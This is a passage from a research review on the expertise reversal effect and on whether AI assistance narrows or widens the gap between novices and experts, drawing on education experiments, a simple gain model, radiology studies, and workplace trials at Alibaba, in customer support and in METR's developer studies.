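According to Learning and the Brain, the effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies in primary schools. The 60 studies averaged just under 100 participants each, which would leave about 25 per group if they were split by both knowledge and teaching method. A pooled average of many small studies is more precise than any one of them, but it can still be too high if studies that found nothing were less likely to be published. Learning and the Brain's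 summary does not cover this problem, known as publication bias.

An interaction like this is easy to miss. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues taught engineering students to analyse electrical circuits. Some students saw a worked example before each practice problem, and others tried the problem first. The researchers found no overall difference between the methods, but in Kalyuga's table the effect of seeing the example first was +0.33 for the 62 students with less knowledge and −0.37 for the 60 with more, which almost cancel out. Anyone following Von Hippel and Schuetze's advice about treatments with no average effect would have missed this result, although here the researchers had a mechanism from which they could predict the reversal.

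Some findings go the other way. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples*, a study of primary school science, describes research on the expertise reversal effect as contradictory. It cites an experiment in which worked examples were particularly effective at teaching mathematical argumentation to students who already knew more. One suggested reason is that such students can better tell which parts of an example are relevant and fit them into what they know. Unlike the electrician, who knows everything in the note, these students still have something to learn from the example and know enough to learn it. Cognitive load theory can accommodate both cases, but only if researchers establish beforehand which information is new to which learners.

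### Load, boredom or too little effort

Guidance might harm experts for reasons that have little to do with working memory. They may find it tedious. Learning and the Brain offers an explanation based on self-determination theory, which holds that people are better motivated when they feel competent, independent and connected to others. Extra support can make a beginner feel more competent, but an expert may feel that someone else is making their decisions.

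Some evidence for this comes from Nückles and colleagues, who asked university students to keep learning journals during a psychology course and gave some of them prompts about what to write. The Chartered College of Teaching overview reports that the prompts helped at the start of the semester. In the second half, the two groups learned equally well, but students with prompts were less motivated and put in less effort. When the researchers gradually removed the prompts as each student improved, those students did better than students who kept them throughout.

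In the gradient descent experiment, Rey and Buchwald found that differences in cognitive load explained the reversal better than differences in overall motivation did. They could not cleanly separate the two, because one part of their motivation measure, how likely people thought they were to succeed, overlapped with a measure of load. Participants also studied for only half an hour, and boredom has more time to build up over a semester, so motivation could matter more in a real course. Kalyuga does not treat the two explanations as mutually exclusive, and suggests that a badly matched load may itself reduce motivation.

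Guidance may also hinder experts by leaving them too little to do. McNamara and colleagues gave readers a science text in two versions, one with added explanations that connected the ideas and one that left gaps. Readers with little background knowledge learned more from the fuller text. Knowledgeable readers did better on problem-solving and inference questions after reading the version with gaps. McNamara's team thought the gaps helped these readers understand the text by making them think harder about it.

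Kalyuga answered that in similar experiments the more knowledgeable participants rated the shorter versions as less demanding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were working harder. The point is fair but not decisive, because the ratings are subjective and people who understood a text well may remember it as easy. Each explanation could also be true of different readers. Both groups in McNamara's study did better with the fuller version on questions about what the text stated directly. The extra explanation did not stop knowledgeable readers from taking in the facts, as it might have if it had overloaded their memory.

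Another problem is that researchers can often fit cognitive load theory to results after seeing them. The pump simulation helped students with little knowledge, and Kalyuga attributed this to the extra guidance it contained. In Kalyuga's own experiment on transforming graphs, students with little knowledge did better with still diagrams (+0.82) and those with more did better with animations (−0.46). Kalyuga's explanation was that beginners could not keep up with the changing pictures. Both explanations are plausible, but someone planning a new animated lesson would struggle to predict from the theory alone which students it would help. The prediction of harm is much firmer for explanations that repeat exactly what a person already knows, as the notes on the wiring diagrams did, but even there the direct evidence is thin. The review *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* found only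 four studies of material that duplicated its own content in another form, although all four pointed to harm for learners with prior knowledge.

### Who counts as an expert

In this research, an expert is usually someone with practice in one narrow kind of task. Kalyuga says this explicitly and identifies such experts by their ability to solve familiar problems fluently and skip steps. By this definition, a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. Professional expertise takes years to develop and includes much more, such as knowing which problem to work on and what to do when a standard method fails.

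The studies separated novices from experts in different ways. In an experiment on coordinate geometry, Kalyuga and Sweller gave high school students a short test and called those above the median more knowledgeable. Yeung and colleagues compared fifth-grade pupils with university students and found that definitions placed inside a text helped the pupils but hindered the university students, who did better with a separate glossary. University students differ from fifth-graders in many ways besides vocabulary. Only a few experiments, such as the one on Shakespeare, used people an outsider might call experts.

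The effect on real professionals is uncertain. They have larger and better organised schemas than a trainee with three weeks' practice, so they should need guidance even less, and may have more existing knowledge to reconcile it with. But they may also be quicker to recognise that an explanation won't help them and skip it, in which case it wouldn't hinder them. The experiments don't show whether professionals would be hindered, because most of the participants had only recently learned the material, and many could not easily avoid the aid.

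Even in a full reversal, experts usually still score higher than novices whichever method they get, according to the Chartered College of Teaching overview. An aid that hinders experts can therefore narrow the gap and still leave them much more capable than novices.

These experiments also mainly measured learning, by testing participants after they had studied the material with or without an aid. Learning is the right outcome for a school to measure, but it can differ from how well people perform while they have the aid. For example, a traveller with a phrasebook can order dinner in a language she never learns.

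The explanations for the reversal differ on when the harm to experts would appear. If guidance harms experts because they have to compare it with what they know, they should be slower or less accurate while using it. If it harms them because it leaves them less to work out for themselves, the harm would appear only later, on a test without the guidance. While using it, they might do better than they would have done alone.

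## How AI assistance differs from an instructional aid

The expertise reversal experiments tested notes, diagrams and worked examples that researchers had prepared in advance. Their results carry over to AI assistance only if four conditions hold there too:

- The aid is correct.
- The user cannot ignore it.
- The outcome is what the user learns.
- The user still does the task.

A chatbot can break the first three, and an autonomous agent (an AI system that carries out a whole task once given a goal) breaks the fourth.

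### AI-made lessons that meet the conditions

Teachers can also use AI just to produce ordinary teaching material, and then the conditions hold about as well as they did in Kalyuga's experiments. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) tested such material in introductory programming courses at Delft University of Technology (151 students) and the University of Toronto Mississauga (961 students). A program trace shows how the values in a program change, line by line, as it runs. The study randomly assigned students to AI-generated, narrated animations of traces or to written explanations of the same steps. One of the researchers edited the videos by hand, so errors were presumably rare.

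At Delft, students who saw the animations scored 5.4 points higher on exercises straight afterwards, mostly because of one topic, the while-loop. At Toronto the difference was only 0.2 points. Neither university found a difference in final exam scores.

Noviello's team did not test whether the animations helped beginners and hindered students who could already program. They asked students about their programming experience at the start of the course, but used the answers only to adjust the averages. In the regression equation for an interaction, this amounts to including the aptitude term (b2·X) and leaving out the interaction term (b3·T·X).

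Noviello and colleagues did find that the effect varied with how engaged students were. At Toronto, the animations helped students who reported low or high engagement with the course and slightly hindered those in between. The researchers compare this to the expertise reversal effect, suggesting that the middle group could already follow the text and found the animation redundant. But engagement is not prior knowledge, and a reversal should be strongest at the top of the scale, where the animations helped. Students also reported their engagement at the end of the course, when those who had seen the animations reported more of one kind of engagement. Grouping students by something the treatment may have changed can produce differences unrelated to how they started out. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it is not evidence of a reversal by prior knowledge.

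### What changes with a chatbot

A chatbot's answers are sometimes false and often can't be recognized as false from their wording, whereas the notes on Kalyuga's wiring diagrams were true. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, wrote on statistics exams. Some errors were easy to spot and mainly caused frustration. Others were fluent explanations of the wrong idea, which students would struggle to identify.

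An aid that is wrong can harm novices most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without the AI. The sample is very small, but the result is the opposite of the expertise reversal effect, since the aid misled the novices and did not affect the experts.

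*The impact of incorrect examples on learning fractions* found that, among 195 sixth-grade students, only the advanced ones improved their knowledge of fractions by studying incorrect examples, while those with little prior knowledge learned more from correct ones. The lessons encouraged students to reflect on the errors, whereas a chatbot's user has to notice its errors before reflecting on them.

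The second condition fails because an expert can close a chatbot that gets in the way. But experts can also ignore good advice. According to research reviewed in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgement, while novices tend to follow poor advice.

Most chatbots are optional, and novices may also fail to use an optional aid when they need it. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a language-model tutor responded to each mistake and guided participants to resolve 64% of their errors. The researchers credit this partly to making the tutor part of the feedback instead of an optional guide at the side of the page.

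As for the third condition, an attacker wants the attack to work and may not care about learning anything. Any harm that appears only in later work without the guidance may never affect people who keep their AI access. (Evidence on later skill conflicts in any case. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, cite several studies in which people did worse after losing access to AI, but in their own experiments medical novices who had trained with AI were slightly more accurate without it than those who had not.)

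Experts may still lose time comparing a chatbot's answers with what they already know. But the comparison is more useful than it was for the Shakespeare experts, because the notes they read were accurate and a chatbot's answers may not be. A programmer who checks a chatbot's code, for example, may find a mistake that would have made it fail.

### A simple model of one step

A small model shows how these differences could change who gains. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a task has one step, which either succeeds or fails, and let

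- s be the probability that the user solves the step alone,
- a be the probability that the AI's answer is right, independently of the user,
- v be the probability that a user without a solution recognises a right answer and applies it,
- h be the probability that a user with a correct solution gives it up for a wrong AI answer.

The AI helps if the user would have failed, the AI is right and the user applies its answer. It does harm if the user would have succeeded, the AI is wrong and the user switches to its answer. In every other case it makes no difference, so

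Gain = (1 − s)·a·v − s·(1 − a)·h

where the gain is the uplift in the probability of success. The table works through three cases.

| Case | User | a | s | v | h | Help | Harm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | Novice | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.010 | +0.35 |
| Levelling | Expert | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.016 | +0.14 |
| Widening | Novice | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.007 | +0.02 |
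| Widening | Expert | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.028 | +0.12 |
| Reversal | Novice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.020 | +0.25 |
| Reversal | Expert | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.029 | 0.057 | −0.03 |

In the first case, AI helps the novice more than the expert, which narrows the gap between them (skill levelling). The expert is better at using the AI's answers but fails only one time in five without them, so has little to gain. In the second case, the step is hard and the AI is usually wrong. When it is right, the expert can often use the answer but the novice rarely can, so the gap grows (skill widening).

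The third case looks like an expertise reversal effect, but it has a different cause. The expert almost always succeeds alone, so the AI can cause many more failures than it can prevent. Working memory plays no part in this. A trial finding that AI helped novices and hindered experts would therefore not be enough to show that cognitive load was responsible.

If v and h were the same for everyone, the gain could be rewritten as

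Gain = a·v − s·[a·v + (1 − a)·h]

and it would always fall as s rose. AI would then narrow the gap in every case. Widening can happen in this model only if experts are better than novices at using right answers or rejecting wrong ones.

Setting the gain to zero gives the point beyond which AI does harm:

s/(1 − s) = [a/(1 − a)]·(v/h)

With the third expert's values for a, v and h, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 6.33, or 9.5, which corresponds to s of about 0.90. This expert succeeds alone 95% of the time, which is above that threshold, so the gain is negative. If the expert were half as likely to give up a correct solution (h = 0.075), the gain would be exactly zero, so a small improvement in judgement is enough to remove the reversal.

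The pattern can also change when a task has several steps. Suppose there are five steps, all of which must succeed, and the levelling numbers apply independently to each. The novice's chance of finishing rises from almost nothing to about 2%, while the expert's rises from about 33% to 72%. So although AI helps the novice more on each step, it raises the expert's chance of completing the whole task by far more.

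Using a single value of a is a big simplification. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer to one version of a physics question in 97% of runs, although 87% of students answered that question correctly. An average accuracy over many questions would not have revealed this failure. The AI's errors also may not be independent of the user's. If the AI tends to fail on the same steps as the user, it prevents fewer failures than the equation predicts, but it also turns fewer successes into failures.

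The value of a can also depend on the user's skill. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) cites earlier research in which novices struggled to ask good questions, filter the results and verify them. A novice who asks a worse question may get a worse answer, so a could be lower for novices than for experts using the same AI system.

### How well people judge AI answers

Researchers can measure v and h by having people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) adopted this method from earlier work. Researchers can estimate v as the share of cases in which the person switched answers, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. They can estimate 1 − h as the share in which the person kept their answer, among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Cases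 where the person and the AI agree from the start can't be used to measure reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied very similar measures to advice from language models.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a similar sequence with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Participants looked for abnormalities in X-rays, then saw a map of where the AI had focused, and finally its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table shows the participants' accuracy before and after both kinds of feedback.

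| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |
| AI wrong | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| All examinations | 49.9% → 54.3% | 57.4% → 64.9% |

These figures give rough estimates for the model. When the AI was right, it corrected about 23% of the students' errors (13.0 of a possible 55.7 points) and about 30% of the radiographers'. When it was wrong, students lost about 16% of their correct answers and radiographers about 6%. Overall, the radiographers' accuracy rose by 7.5 points and the students' by 4.4, so the gap between them widened slightly. This fits the model's prediction for a weak AI, but each participant saw only three examinations, and the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant.

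Other radiology studies suggest that AI narrows the gap between less and more experienced readers. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more from AI. In one, 18 readers looked for lung nodules, and AI brought the sensitivity of those with under five years' experience close to that of readers with ten years or more. However, many of the studies in the review had only one reader at a given level of experience.

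The model may overstate how much experts gain. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reviews research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Experts can't benefit from their ability to judge an answer if they have already decided not to consider it. If the expert in the widening case had a v of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the expert's gain would fall from 0.12 to 0.03, barely above the novice's.

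How quickly people find out whether an answer was right matters too. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned within a few rounds to rely more on accurate advice than on inaccurate advice. But the researchers told them the right answer each time, and acknowledge that such prompt, clear feedback may be unusual in practice.

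Expertise probably matters more in some kinds of misuse than in others, depending on how quickly and clearly a user can see whether the AI's advice worked. Software often either runs or fails within seconds, so a novice can try an answer and discard it without understanding what was wrong. In laboratory work, a result may take days and a failure may have many possible causes, so a novice would depend much more on being able to judge the advice beforehand. Experts would still have some advantage in software, because a program can run without doing what its user wanted.

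### When an agent does the whole task

Now suppose that an agent does the whole task and the user accepts whatever it produces. Everyone succeeds with probability a, so the gain is

a − s

and v and h no longer matter. With the numbers from the levelling case (a = 0.8), the novice gains 0.70 and the expert gains nothing, because the expert already succeeds 80% of the time. With the numbers from the widening case (a = 0.3), the novice gains 0.28 and the expert loses 0.10. An agent can therefore turn widening into levelling even if the AI itself gets no better. Experts who know how good they are would do the second task themselves, so their real loss would be close to zero.

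AI already does some tasks alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

Leaving a person in charge can lower the success rate below what the AI achieves alone. Sánchez also discusses a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, physicians who used it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of physicians was small enough to be chance. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from scans. The AI classified 25 of the 30 cases correctly (83.3%). Novices without AI averaged 67.8%, and those who could see its predictions only while diagnosing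 averaged 75.5%. The novices who saw the predictions disagreed with the AI in about 23% of the cases where it was right. If they had copied it every time, they would have gained 15.5 points instead of 7.7.

However, copying would be a poor rule for someone more accurate than the AI. The formula a − s also assumes that the agent works equally well for everybody, but a user may have to choose a realistic goal, supply missing information or notice that the agent has gone wrong. If experts do these things better, a is higher for them, and the agent may no longer close the gap between them and novices. The education experiments offer little guidance on this, because they studied people who were doing the work themselves. (A later section covers agents in cyber tests.)

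### Who has to check the output

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) define the judgement burden as the expertise and effort a user needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. They proposed the idea to explain why AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in some workplace trials and widened it in others. The burden depends on how much the output varies in quality and on who checks it.

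Dang and Nguyen expect stronger users to gain more from AI output if users have to check it themselves, because checking takes knowledge, time and confidence. They expect weaker users to gain more if an expert checks the output first, because it then supplies what weaker users lack and mostly repeats what stronger users know. In the model, perfect checking and correction would raise a to 1, and the gain would be (1 − s)·v. Novices then gain more unless they cannot use even a correct answer, as was the case for Seufert's least knowledgeable students.

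They tested the second prediction in a first-year economics course at a UK university. The course has two halves, microeconomics and macroeconomics, and a single exam with 50 marks for each. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant checked everything and revised or regenerated what was vague or wrong. The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. The study covered 85 students in each year.

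| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

The estimated effect of access is the difference between the two changes, 0.73 − (−1.61) = 2.34 marks. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both halves would have changed by the same amount without the materials.

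Almost all of the effect was on low marks. The number of students scoring under 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second-class result, fell from 20 to 9 in macroeconomics and rose from 6 to 16 in microeconomics. Macroeconomics therefore improved by 21 students out of 85, or 24.7 percentage points, relative to microeconomics. The estimated gain was 11 marks at the 10th percentile (95% interval 5 to 13) and about zero from the 30th percentile upwards. There was no detectable effect at the first-class boundary of 35 marks.

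This matches the prediction, but most of the average effect comes from the fall in microeconomics. The rise in macroeconomics was not statistically significant on its own. Dang and Nguyen had only one earlier year for comparison, so they could not check whether the two halves normally move together. Students also revised for both halves at once, and some may have shifted time from microeconomics to macroeconomics because it had new materials. If so, the correlation between students' marks in the two halves should have fallen. It rose from 0.28 to 0.48, but that change could be due to chance and does not rule out this explanation.

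The average also depends on the eight students who did worst in macroeconomics in the first year. Without them, it falls from 2.34 to 1.41 marks and is no longer statistically significant. The change at the 30-mark boundary depends less on them, and is 19.9 points when they are excluded.

The results by mark level are not quite an aptitude-treatment interaction either, because Dang and Nguyen sorted students by their exam marks, which the materials may have affected, and had no measure of what students knew beforehand. They also compared different students in the two years. A higher mark at the 10th percentile shows that the bottom of the distribution moved up. To conclude that the weakest students gained most, we would also have to assume that the materials left students in roughly the same order.

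No group received the same materials unchecked, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Extra podcasts and practice questions might help weaker students whoever made or checked them, so the results are consistent with the judgement-burden account but don't test its central claim. Dang and Nguyen suggest randomly assigning students to checked and unchecked versions of the same material. The unchecked version would be closer to a would-be attacker's situation, since an attacker using a chatbot usually has no tutor to correct its answers.

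## What workplace trials show about novices and experts using AI

In the economics course, a teaching assistant checked the AI materials before students saw them. At work, people usually have to judge AI output themselves, and they mostly want to finish a task rather than learn from it. Economists and management researchers have been running workplace trials of AI since about 2023, and several of these trials compared weaker workers with stronger ones. AI narrowed the gap between the two groups in some trials and widened it in others, and in two it seems to have made skilled people worse at their work.

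The trials measure skill in different ways. A "high performer" may be someone with good customer ratings, a profitable business or more years of education. Few of the trials included both real beginners and leading experts.

### Where weaker workers gained more

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and did higher-quality work. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the average gain was 14% and the gain for novice and low-skilled workers was 34%, with minimal impact on experienced workers.

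The researchers found suggestive evidence that the assistant passes on the habits of the company's best agents. If so, an expert who reads its suggestions is often reading advice she already follows, like the electrician with the annotated wiring diagram. The company did not assign access at random, so the estimates depend on comparing agents who got the assistant early with agents who were still waiting for it.

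Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang randomised access to ChatGPT in an online experiment in which 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT raised the quality of their writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations, and that people who wrote less well without AI gained more.

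Some of this levelling may have little to do with the workers. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", in which people submit the AI's text unchanged. If everyone did that, the gap between novices and experts would disappear, as it does when an agent does the whole task.

Cruces and colleagues looked for this in their own experiment. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina and gave each an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to work through several sources of information, diagnose the problem and write a reply proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a university or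 other tertiary course with people who had less education.

AI access raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.834 in the more educated group. The more educated group led by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, so the gap shrank by about three quarters. Scores still varied considerably among participants with AI, which suggests that the gap did not shrink simply because everyone reached the top of the scale.

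Immediately after the task, all the participants answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who had not, and the less educated ones did slightly better (by 0.171 standard deviations), so they had not merely pasted its output. Among people who used AI heavily, though, their own effort made little difference to the quality of the reply but a large difference to how well they answered the questions afterwards. Someone who only wants the reply can therefore get most of the benefit with little work.

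The chat logs show that some of the gap remained because more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better. Both groups still got substantial help from it.

Education differs from expertise in a field, and the researchers chose a task that needed no specialist knowledge. The experiment therefore resembles the older research on general ability, in which structured teaching helped less able students most, more than it resembles a comparison of novices with experts. It shows that AI can substitute for general skills such as reading data and writing clearly, but it doesn't show whether AI can substitute for knowledge of a subject.

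### Where stronger workers gained more

In Kenya, AI advice appears to have helped the owners of successful small businesses and harmed the owners of struggling ones. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some entrepreneurs access to a business assistant based on GPT-4 and tracked their revenues and profits. They found no detectable effect on average, but the effect was more than 0.20 standard deviations lower for entrepreneurs who started out as low performers than for those who started out as high performers. The assistant reduced low performers' results by nearly 10% and may have improved high performers' results by over 15%.

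This is a disordinal interaction, but in the opposite direction from the expertise reversal effect, because the aid harmed the weaker group. The researchers say only that high performers "may" have gained, so that gain is less certain than the difference between the groups.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers compared the questions people asked, the advice they got, and the advice they acted on. The questions and the advice received do not appear to explain it, since they were similar for high and low performers. The two groups differed in which advice they put into practice. In the gain model, the AI's accuracy was much the same for both groups, but high performers were better at picking out the answers that suited them. Few trials isolate this step so clearly, and the result is some of the best evidence that the judgement burden can decide who gains.

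A business owner also has little chance to correct a bad choice quickly. Because profits depend on the weather, the neighbours' prices and much else, an owner who follows poor advice may not realise it for months, and may never be sure. A customer-support agent usually knows within minutes whether a suggestion has satisfied the customer.

Cruces and colleagues list other studies in which stronger people gained more. In a university debating competition, Roldan found larger gains for abler debaters. Daniotti and colleagues analysed data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones, with little sign of benefit for those early in their careers. But in three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, with 4,867 developers in all, those given access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the effect was larger for less experienced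 developers.

The conflict over programmers is hard to resolve because the studies have different weaknesses. Daniotti's team observed developers who chose whether to use AI, and experienced developers may differ in when and how they adopt it. Cui's team randomised access to AI but counted completed tasks, and that count can rise when people merely split their work into smaller pieces.

### Customer service at Alibaba

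The trial that looks most like an expertise reversal took place at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 agents who handled complaints, refunds and returns by text chat. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen agents had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

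On average, agents with access identified the problem 8.2% faster, and customers rated them 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale. Access did not change how often customers came back within three days with the same problem. Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the trial.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Average rating before and during the trial, with AI | Change | Estimated effect of AI access |
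|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 → 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The estimated effects fall steadily from 0.81 points for the lowest fifth to −0.28 for the highest, and both of these effects are statistically significant. The interaction between the two groups is about 1.1 points on a scale that runs only from one to five.

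That is probably too large, because an agent's average over four weeks is partly luck. Each agent had about 37 rated chats, and single ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so chance alone moves a typical agent's average by about 0.3 points (1.8 ÷ √37). The lowest fifth therefore includes many agents who had a bad month, and the highest fifth many who had a good one. Both groups' averages would have moved back towards the middle even without AI, an effect called regression to the mean.

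Randomisation can deal with this problem if researchers compare agents with and without AI inside each fifth. The regression Ni and colleagues describe allows for one change over time shared by all agents, but not for a separate change in each fifth. The last two columns of the table are close to each other, as they would be if the estimates included the drift. Calculating how much of the 1.1 points is drift would require the control agents' ratings in each fifth.

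The problem affects other measures less, because the researchers did not sort agents by them. In the highest fifth, the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points, and no other fifth showed a significant change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small fall in quality among their best agents, so some harm to the best agents is plausible, but it may be slight.

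Ni and colleagues think that AI disturbed the routine by which the best agents at Alibaba divided their attention among the two or three chats they handle at once. Using the assistant increased these agents' time away from a given chat by about 24%, although that estimate is only weakly significant. The delays came later in the chat, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions. If the harm is real, it doesn't seem to come from the sources cognitive load theory would suggest. The best agents took no longer than the others to accept or reject a suggestion. They also weren't relying on the AI too much, since they used suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth.

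Even the best of these agents had been in the job for less than a year, and for about four months on average. Like Kalyuga's trained apprentices, they had become good at a narrow task within weeks or months. Their results don't show how the assistant would affect someone with ten years' experience.

### Experienced programmers working on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied people with far more experience. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and typically had over a million lines of code.

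Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

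The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers would think it had taken 48.

These programmers could stop using AI at any time and had good reason to know how long their own work takes, but they did not notice that AI was slowing them down. Harm that a trial finds in experts may therefore last longer outside the trial than one would expect.

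The trial had no novice arm, so it shows that AI slowed experts down but can't show whether there is an interaction between AI and expertise. AI might have slowed novices down even more on the same tasks, because they would have had to understand a million lines of unfamiliar code before they could judge its suggestions.

The trial also provides some evidence about expertise, because even a veteran knows some parts of a project better than others. For roughly the second half of the tasks, the programmers rated beforehand how familiar they were with that type of work. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One programmer using an unfamiliar tool thought AI had saved him three hours, while another said AI could not compete with him in a specialised part of the code that he maintained himself. The expertise reversal effect would predict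 this pattern, and comparing the same people on different tasks avoids many of the problems of comparing novices with experts. But Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate and warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subsets of tasks.

The researchers looked into 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five. Two were the programmers' familiarity with their projects and their optimism about AI, which may have led them to use it too much. The other three were that the AI struggled in such large projects, lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and often produced output that was not good enough. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. In the gain model, the AI's accuracy is low and the programmer would almost certainly succeed alone, so the AI has little chance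 to help, and every wrong answer takes time to find and reject.

### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
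| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, AI went from slowing the returning programmers down to speeding them up in less than a year, although both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty.

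The trial therefore lacks many of the people and tasks AI helps most, so it probably underestimates the benefit. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but it calls the new data very weak evidence about how much. The first trial is still sound evidence that AI could hinder experts in early 2025, but poor evidence that it hinders them now.

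The second trial doesn't show whether novices or experts gain more. Its new programmers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. If familiarity and project size caused the original slowdown, AI should have helped the new programmers more than the returning ones. If anything, it helped them less, but the intervals are so wide and there was so much self-selection that this is weak evidence either way.

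### Tasks beyond the AI's competence, or the worker's

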